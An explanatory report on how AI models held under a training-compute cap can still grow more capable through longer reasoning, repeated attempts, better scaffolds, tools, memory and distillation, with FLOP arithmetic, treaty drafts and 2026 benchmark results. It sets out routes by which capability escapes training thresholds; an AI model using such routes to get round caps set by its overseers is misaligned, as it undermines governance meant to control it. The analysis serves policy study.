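# How AI models under a training cap can keep gaining capability: scaffolding, inference compute and distillation

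## What a training cap freezes and what it leaves free

A training cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. The idea comes from proposals for regulating the most advanced systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews draft international agreements, most of which rely on a threshold of training computation above which a model faces oversight or a ban. The proposals limit computation because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more of it in training, and because it is easier to detect and count than capability.

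A training cap restricts only training. People can keep running existing models and looking for ways to get better work out of them. How much they can improve that work depends on what training does to a model and on what happens after training.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model is a mathematical function. It takes text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this by multiplying and adding with billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. These weights hold almost everything the model "knows", and two models with the same design but different weights behave differently.

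Training sets the model's weights, which start out close to random. At each step the model receives a passage of text and computes its predictions (the forward pass). The training program compares these predictions with the tokens that came next and measures the error. A backward pass then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The first long run of this process, over trillions of tokens, is called pre-training.

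Post-training is any training after pre-training. A developer may fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a checker (a program, a person or another model) scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Post-training has a different purpose from pre-training, but it uses the same machinery to change the model's weights.

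Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses only the forward pass. The model produces one token, the software adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. With no error measurement or backward pass, the weights stay the same. A model can appear to learn during a conversation because each new token depends on all the text before it, but only the text changes, and a new conversation starts with the same weights. A company can later train on its users' conversations, but it has to decide to start a new training run.

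A training cap freezes the function that turns a given text into a set of probabilities. People can still choose what text goes in, how many times the function runs, and what other software does with the results.

### Counting the computation

The unit for both activities is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the two approximations that researchers still use. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. Then:

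- training costs about 6 × N × D FLOP in total;
- inference costs about 2 × N FLOP for each token.

The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it has to compute two sets of derivatives, one for the weights and one for the intermediate values. That makes two operations per weight per token for the forward pass and about four for the backward pass, or about six in total.

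Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁴ FLOP. Once trained, the model can write a 10,000-token answer, long enough for substantial reasoning before the conclusion, with 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁴, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The training run therefore uses as much compute as about 700 million such answers.

On these formulas, 6ND divided by 2N is 3D, so inference compute equals training compute once a model has processed three tokens for every token in its training set, regardless of the model's size. In the example, that is 7.2 trillion tokens.

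A single user's inference takes very little computation compared with training. Someone who uses a thousand times as much computation on one hard problem as the answer above required has still used less than 1/700,000 of the training computation, far below any threshold set at the scale of training runs. But if ten million users of a service each asked for ten answers like the one above every day, their combined use would match the training run in about a week.

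The formulas are rough, and two corrections matter later. First, many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) notes, N has to mean the active parameters, not the full count. Second, the 2N figure omits the work of relating each token to those before it. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this work, as a fraction of 2N, is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's internal width. For a model about 8,000 units wide, this adds a tenth to the compute at 10,000 tokens and doubles it at 100,000. Estimates of inference compute based on parameter counts alone will therefore be too low for very long tasks.

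The same arithmetic applies to post-training. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/2,400 of the original run. Reinforcement learning is harder to count because it includes inference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N FLOP per token for a forward pass to generate the answers, 2N for a second pass in which a reference copy of the model evaluates them, and the usual 6N for the training update, or 10N in total. The first two steps, which make up two fifths of the total, change no weights, so whoever drafts a cap has to decide whether to count them.

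### The cap as a treaty, and the models that already exist

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts an early and simple version of the cap, with two thresholds. States would prohibit all AI systems, civilian and military, above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between that threshold and the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and information security rules. The 70-billion-parameter model described above would fall just over the Moratorium Threshold.

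Miotti's draft treaty defines "compute" broadly enough to include the resources for running a model, but its thresholds count only the compute used to develop one. Parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, because Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less computation over time, partly due to the discovery of new prompting techniques. A prompt changes no weights, so this reason implies that a model can become more capable after its training has ended. If a new technique made one existing model dangerous, the parties could lower the threshold below that model's training compute, but this would also catch every other model of similar size. They could also use a separate clause that obliges states to prohibit the development and use of human-level AI and other highly dangerous systems. This clause has no compute figure, so they could apply it to a single model, though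 the draft includes no test for deciding when a model has become that dangerous. States would also prepare emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by withdrawing access to it over the internet.

All of these measures can apply to existing models, because the treaty does not exempt them. It prohibits developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any model above the Moratorium Threshold, so existing models above it could not be kept.

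Applying a cap to models already in use is hard to imagine in practice, and it gets harder each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, a threshold ten times Miotti's limit, and businesses and private users have built a great deal on such models. Some developers also publish their weights, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. For this reason, the later draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does not restrict the use of existing models. A new training run needs many chips in one place for a long time, so a government has some chance of finding and stopping it. A cap designed to be enforceable will therefore probably ban new training above the line, allow little or no further training of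 old models, and let people keep using existing ones.

Lowering the threshold does nothing about existing models once they are exempt, so a government worried about better prompting would need another rule, such as Miotti's separate ban on highly dangerous systems. The exemption is reasonable if existing models are tolerable today and will remain about as capable as they are now. The first condition can be tested, but the second is a prediction about what people can do with fixed weights.

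### What a deployment-only permit would allow

A government could write the exemption into a licence by issuing a deployment-only permit, which would let the holder run an existing model but not train it further. The holder could keep the weights, copy them onto more chips, sell access, give the model any instructions and connect it to other software. It could not fine-tune the model or apply reinforcement learning, except perhaps within a small allowance. Unless the permit had further conditions, it would not limit how much computation went into each task or what the holder and its customers did with the model's text, including training other models on it.

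No such permit appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026, though some proposals come close. The training thresholds that governments have adopted impose duties but don't prohibit training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches an obligation to inference.

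The nearest live proposal is a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before anyone deployed such a system. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would be triggered at 10²⁵ training operations, and that the Senate and House versions were both still in committee after the November elections. If existing services kept running during the pause, their operators would be in much the same position as holders of deployment-only permits. But the bill may never become law, because the president can veto it. Wiblin notes in *A plan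 for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be hard to find at present levels of concern.

Companies have meanwhile set some limits for themselves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It also announced a trial rule, described in Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, under which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The waiting period is unusual because it restricts the use of finished weights. No regulator required either measure.

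### Routes around fixed weights

Somebody who holds a capped model, one whose weights may no longer change or may change only slightly, has several ways to get more from it. Three of them leave the weights alone:

- **More inference compute.** The model writes out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempts the same problem many times so that a checker can pick out a good attempt.
- **Better scaffolds.** A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and lets it act in a loop, and engineers can improve that software without touching the model.
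- **Automated search for scaffolds.** A program, often with a language model inside it, writes many variants of a prompt or scaffold, tests them and keeps the ones that score best.

An inspector who compared the file of weights before and after any of this would find it identical to the last digit.

The other two routes create new weights:

- **Distillation.** A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.
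- **Training on the results of extra inference.** The model spends a great deal of computation on hard problems, a checker keeps the answers that are right, and a training run then teaches the same model or a successor to reach such answers more directly.

Distillation and training on inference results both involve a training run, so a cap can apply to them, but whether it does depends on the size of the run. If the 70-billion-parameter model generates 10 billion tokens and a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter student on them once, the training takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than half of Miotti's lower threshold, below which his treaty requires no safeguards. Generating the tokens takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than three times as much, and all of it is inference. A regulator who counted only training would therefore miss most of the computation.

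The border between the two groups is mostly clear, but adapters could mislead an inspector. Developers often fine-tune a model by adding a small set of new parameters, called an adapter, and training only those. The model then behaves differently, although an inspector would find the original weight file unchanged. It makes sense to treat this as training, because a backward pass has adjusted numbers that the model now computes with. A prompt found by an automated search after thousands of trials can also change how the model behaves, but the search adjusted only text, so a cap on training does not cover it.

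## Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Using more inference compute is the simplest way to make a model more capable without changing its weights. The model can reason for longer, which researchers call sequential scaling, or make many separate attempts, from which one answer is chosen, which they call parallel scaling. Game-playing programs relied on extra computation during play long before language models did. IBM's Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million chess positions a second (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*).

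### One long chain or many attempts

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so if it has to answer at once, it can apply only that much computation to the problem. Writing out its working first allows more computation, and each step becomes text that later steps can use. The model can then split a calculation into pieces, detect a contradiction and return to an earlier step.

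In repeated attempts, the software gives the model the same prompt many times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and an unlikely early step sometimes leads to a solution that the other attempts miss. The final answer can then be chosen by a majority vote, a program that tests the answers, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to score them.

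Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared repeated attempts with revision on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Their model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, either wrote a number of separate answers or revised its own answer the same number of times. Revising did slightly better. The researchers then sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the model solved each one in 2,048 tries. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of the two methods did better on harder ones, probably because revision improves an answer that is nearly right and a fresh attempt can take a different approach. By choosing the mixture to suit the difficulty, they beat plain repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 answers where the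 plain method needed 256. They did not count the computation used to estimate the difficulty, so a real user would save less.

Speed can matter more than total computation. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Longer reasoning gave more accuracy per token, but a majority vote over parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. Chips can work on many attempts at once, whereas the tokens in a single chain must be generated one after another. Very long chains also take more computation per token. For the earlier example of a model 8,000 units wide, one chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 45% more computation than ten attempts of 10,000 tokens.

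### Coverage and the checker

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 2%, the chance that all k = 100 attempts fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so coverage is about 87%. Coverage passes one half at the 35th attempt. The user still has to choose one of the hundred answers. If a selector finds the correct answer 60% of the time when there is one, the system scores 0.87 × 0.6, or about 52%. With a perfect checker it would score 87%, and with a random choice it would score 2%.

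In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured both halves of this calculation with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43%. With five attempts, DeepSeek's model fixed more bugs than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one in the same software, for less than a third of the price. These figures assume a very good checker, though, because the researchers picked out successful attempts with the same tests they used for grading. A programmer with an unsolved bug often has no such tests.

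Their results on MATH show what happens without one. For the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, but the best of three common selection methods, based on majority votes and a reward model, improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote picks the model's most frequent answer, so it cannot find a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. The best method found the right answer in about 49% of the covered problems at 100 attempts and in about 42% at 10,000, so the fixed 60% in the example above is generous for large k.

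Better selection may be possible. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers on easier arithmetic problems, and found that over 90% were sound, even on problems the model rarely solved. A good checker would therefore usually have sound reasoning to recognise. The checker is separate from the model, so it can improve even when a training cap prevents the model from doing so. If somebody writes a better testing program years after the weights were frozen, the system's score can rise towards the coverage the model already had.

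A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers does the most harm on hard problems. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, 100 attempts produce on average two right answers and about one accepted wrong one, so about two-thirds of accepted answers are right. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, 1,000 attempts produce on average one right answer and about ten accepted wrong ones. Real tests both accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, and that the tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

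### Problems of unequal difficulty

The coverage formula holds for one problem. Across a benchmark, p varies from problem to problem, so the average success rate on a single attempt poorly predicts coverage over many attempts.

If the problems instead fall into five equally large groups, which the model solves with probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% per attempt, a single attempt still solves about 2% of them on average. Ten attempts solve about 15%, 100 solve 35%, a thousand solve 55% and ten thousand solve 75%. If all the problems were equally difficult, 100 attempts would solve nearly 90%. Each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly one more group within reach, which adds about 20 percentage points.

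The measured curves have a similar shape. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often follows c ≈ exp(a × k^b), where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. As the number of attempts k grows, coverage rises towards 100% more and more slowly, and over much of the range each doubling of k adds a nearly equal amount. Coverage can fall far short of what the simple formula predicts. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems on one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86%.

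A smaller case comes from *FrontierMath Tier 4*, in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on very hard mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro attempted the 48 problems twice. Each run solved six, four of them the same, so the two runs together solved eight. If all the problems had been equally difficult for the model, two runs would have solved about eleven between them on average.

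Some problems remain unsolved even after thousands of attempts. All eight models in the Pythia family, whose training data probably contained less code, scored zero on the programming contests after 10,000 attempts per problem. With unlimited attempts, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write a correct solution.

### How much training can inference replace?

Since a cap limits training compute, it would help to know how much extra inference makes up for a given amount of missing training. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, an early study for Epoch AI, estimated this from game-playing programs, code generation and other cases. They expected the exchange rate to depend mainly on the type of task:

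| Type of task | Extra inference per task | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

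They had seen inference replace the most training only in programming problems and formal mathematics, and expected few economically important tasks to allow as much. Each technique also works only up to a point, after which more inference replaces no further training. Combining techniques usually gives less than the sum of their separate effects.

These multipliers are large, but they apply to a very small starting figure. Villalobos and Atkinson observe that a single inference tends to take about the square root of the training compute, which is about 10¹² FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A millionfold increase brings it to 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the training compute, which is feasible for one actor with a few important problems.

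Snell and colleagues compared giving a small model more inference compute with using a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of data. Let X be the small model's training compute and Y the inference compute its owner expects to use. The larger model would use 14X + 14Y in total. Training the small model takes only X, so with the same total compute its owner can use 13X + 14Y for inference, which is 14 + 13X/Y times the amount originally expected. That is about 258 times if the owner expects to generate 0.16 tokens for every training token, but only about 16 times if the owner expects to generate 22.

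The small model generally won on easy and intermediate questions when there were few tokens to generate. The larger model tended to win when there were many, and on the hardest questions extra inference helped very little at any budget. Under a cap, nobody may train the larger model, so the holder of the small one can disregard training compute and use far more than the 258-fold allowance on a single question. But the results on the hardest questions suggest that this model would still have failed most of them.

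*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a much more dramatic result, in which a model with 1 billion parameters beats one with 405 billion on a set of 500 MATH problems after careful tuning of the search. However, the small model used a separately trained reward model, and the best search method depended heavily on which reward model it was. High-school mathematics also suits this approach because the problems mostly require reasoning from facts that even small models have learned. Extra inference does little for a model that lacks the facts.

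*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate from a wider range of models, grouping published benchmark results by training compute and tokens used. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. The paper estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match the larger model, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both values are within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for ordinary language tasks. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses a similar rule of thumb, that each order of magnitude of extra inference can replace 0.7 orders of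 magnitude of training, to argue that extra inference could undermine training thresholds.

The models in the two groups differ in age, design and training method as well as in compute, so the comparison is less controlled than an experiment. The same analysis includes a cleaner comparison between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks, so a single exchange rate between training and inference compute hides large differences between tasks.

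### What larger budgets bought in 2026

The models in the 2024 experiments are now far behind the frontier. Newer models can work for hours as agents in scaffolds that let them run commands and see the results, so a longer run combines longer reasoning with more trial and error.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied such runs with the security company Irregular in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used a tool that condensed the earlier history to fit the model's context window. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. A run at the full limit cost around $10 on average, and always less than $60.

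AISI extended the work to other fields in *More compute, more capability*. Increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack on a computer system. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern for separate attempts, but here the agent can check its work along the way and correct its course.

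The same study measured each model's 80% time horizon in cyber tasks, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, with no change to the weights. A safety test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have missed most of this capability.

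AISI suggests that the rise is steady because each increase in the token budget brings slightly longer tasks within reach. The fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task grew almost in proportion to the time the task takes a person, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. The relationship is based only on cyber and software tasks and varies considerably between tasks.

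Mathematics provides a harder test with a nearly perfect checker. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for formal proofs that a program can check step by step. Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Selection takes no extra work on this test because Lean verifies the proofs, so the whole difficulty is coverage, or producing a correct proof at all. The score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

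Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch records such outside solutions separately from the official scores, as it does its own extra attempts with larger budgets or different software. Since the models, software and spending all varied, the difference between 2 and 17 does not measure what more inference adds to a fixed model.

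### Where the returns stop

If each doubling of inference compute raises performance by the same amount, ten such gains require about a thousand times the compute and twenty require about a million times. Performance has no fixed maximum under this logarithmic pattern. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the pattern from a simplified model of reasoning as a search through a network of skills, so it probably reflects something general about hard tasks.

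Many curves do flatten completely, though. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games, plots scores against the cost per task. On the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, each line joins one model's results at different levels of reasoning, and ARC Prize notes that the lines typically level off as thinking time increases. An earlier ARC Prize comparison, from the time of OpenAI's o3, found that spending more improved accuracy on its first set of puzzles, but that all the systems failed on the second. Ruiloba Portilla also finds a plateau among the models from every half-year he examined. In the later periods, the plateau comes at higher scores and usually at larger budgets. His curves join different models, so they are weaker evidence of how much any single model could improve.

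More computation also can't rescue every long run, because an agent may make a fatal mistake early and spend the rest of its budget on an approach that cannot work. AISI and Irregular therefore tracked the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It fell at first as the budget grew, because few short runs succeed, and later rose as the extra tokens went to runs that could no longer succeed. At that point it makes more sense to start a new attempt.

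How soon a model reaches its plateau depends on its training. Snell and colleagues could not get useful revisions from PaLM 2 by prompting, so they fine-tuned it to revise and trained a reward model to judge the results. The fine-tuned model still turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones when it kept revising, so they needed a selector to recover the correct answers from earlier revisions. Under a strict cap, someone with an equally old model could not do that fine-tuning.

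Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, learn to use long chains of thought through reinforcement learning before their release. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that this was worth a tenfold increase in training compute on some mathematics and science tests. AISI found that models released from November 2025 onwards benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. Earlier models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, and soon stopped benefiting from longer runs. A cap at the end of 2026 would therefore come after models had learned to use large budgets well, leaving much more to gain from longer runs than the same cap would have left two years earlier.

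### The falling price of inference

An operator can make a capped model cheaper to run without changing its weights, by moving it to newer chips, writing more efficient serving software and processing more requests together. Repeated attempts are well suited to these savings. Brown and colleagues point out that attempts at one problem share a prompt, which the system need not process again each time. They also note that nobody is waiting for each reply, as a user would in a chat, so the operator can keep the chips fully occupied.

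With logarithmic returns, each doubling of tokens raises the success rate by the same number of percentage points. If the price per token halves, the same spending buys twice as many tokens and so produces one such gain. AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which implies a gain of about five points per doubling. At that rate, a price that halves every year would add about five points a year at constant spending until the model reaches its plateau.

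Published figures suggest a much faster decline. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. His own figure for the cost of running a well-known collection of benchmarks is 73-fold. By the same arithmetic, a 50-fold fall would add 28 points in a year. But these figures track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. When a developer releases a small new model that matches last year's large one, the recorded price drops sharply, although the large model may cost as much to run as before. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers have been making models smaller for the amount of training they receive, which is one reason for the decline. A cap would prevent much of the decline that comes from new small models, except where developers could still train them below its threshold.

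A frozen model benefits only from savings on chips and serving. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a 90% fall in the cost per unit of inference over 18 months. That is about 4.6-fold a year, which would add 11 points on the same assumption. Even that fall may partly reflect changes of model. None of these sources isolates the price of running one fixed set of weights over several years, which is the figure a regulator would need.

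Lower prices also let more people use an existing capability. If prices fell tenfold, AISI's average run of 50 million tokens would cost $1 instead of $10, and a user who could previously afford only one attempt could afford ten.

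## Prompts, tools, memory and agent loops

The long runs AISI tested depended on the scaffold as well as tokens. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to run the model's commands, feed back the results and determine when to stop.

### One turn of the loop

An agent is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, built one to play ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of puzzle games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gives no rules, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. One turn of the agent goes like this:

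1. The scaffold sends the model about 30 lines of instructions, the current board and as much recent history as fits.
2. The model reasons and proposes an action. It can ask for a tool, such as a text search or a short Python program, or it can give up to 20 moves in the game.
3. Ordinary software carries out the request.
4. The result, such as the program's output or the new board, goes back to the model as more text.
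5. The scaffold adds each move, the model's plan and the resulting board to a log file.
6. The scaffold checks whether to continue. It stops when the agent has finished the game or used up its 500 moves, and otherwise starts another turn.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, express this loop in three equations. If h is the history so far, a the action and o the observation that comes back, then:

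a = π(h), o = E(a), new h = h + (a, o)

Here π is the model's way of choosing an action from the history h, and E is the environment, including the tools. A training cap fixes the model inside π, but engineers can still change E and what goes into h. Either change can lead the same model to a different action.

### Prompts and tools

A prompt can bring out a skill that the weights already contain. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 technique that makes models write out their reasoning. Reasoning models now do this without a special prompt, so most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting is already in current models' weights.

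How a prompt presents the problem still matters. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, tried nine ways of writing a coloured grid as text and found that a poor choice lowered performance by around 10%. Detailed instructions on how to reason made results worse on the hardest puzzles. Land attributes this to the model putting effort into following the instructions and to separate attempts becoming too alike. He noticed the effect while developing his system and did not test it in a controlled experiment.

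Tools give a model what its weights lack, such as exact arithmetic, facts newer than the training data and the ability to change a file. SWE-agent, an early agent for fixing the SWE-bench bugs, gave models special commands for viewing and editing code. Fox and colleagues ran some of their tests on its much simpler successor, Mini SWE Agent, which has about 200 lines of code and whose only tool is the command line.

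They also measured what individual tools add. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same log of past moves in every test, but a different set of tools:

| Tools available | Score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Python made the largest difference, probably because it lets the agent build a working copy of the game and plan inside it. In one game, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. The agent wrote a program that searched combinations of positions and found routes of more than 50 moves, which would be very hard to work out in prose.

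### Memory

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its performance often declines before the window is full. A scaffold can store other text in files and let the model look it up.

Fox and colleagues tested how much this helps by comparing their agent with an otherwise identical one that had no log but could still write notes and save boards. The log added between 15.7 and 21.0 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. An agent that writes its own notes has to predict what will matter later, whereas the log keeps everything. When they cut GPT-5.5's working context from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent with the log did about as well as before and the agent without it got worse.

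A log can also carry experience from one task to the next. NetHack is a dungeon game that can take over 10,000 moves and ends for good when the character dies. Its benchmark score estimates how often a human who got as far as the agent would go on to win. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.6 play five consecutive games in the same dungeon, with and without a log. The log helped only a little in the first game, but after five games the best score averaged 24.5% with it and 13.5% without it. Both agents had five chances to get lucky, so luck alone doesn't explain the difference. The agent with the log had learned from its earlier games, in the everyday sense, without any change to its weights.

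### Checks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a check catches half the errors and the agent repairs them, the error rate falls to 0.5% per step and the chance of success rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. With the same check, an agent would have less than a 1% chance of completing a 1,000-step task. The check would have to catch 95% of the errors to raise that chance to 61%.

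The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a model that has misunderstood the task may make the same mistake at many steps and then approve its own work. A check is therefore more useful when it draws on evidence other than the model's own judgment. In one game, Fox and colleagues' agent replayed its logged moves through its own simulation and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. Any mismatch showed that the agent had the rules wrong.

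Another approach is to have a separate agent check the work. Anthropic reports that better prompts and scaffolds improved Claude's web design and programming well beyond the starting level, but that progress then stalled. Its engineers responded by splitting the work among three agents, one to plan, one to write the software and one to evaluate it (InfoQ, *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*, 2026).

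### One model in two scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's performance on a set of unpublished games in two scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model has to decide what to keep in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the earlier part, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

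| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Total cost, Standard (rounded) | Total cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

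The two commonly quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best for each harness and come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 points at the high setting. Better memory also made up for less reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used about half the tokens.

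OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much here. In July, OpenAI's researchers investigated the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

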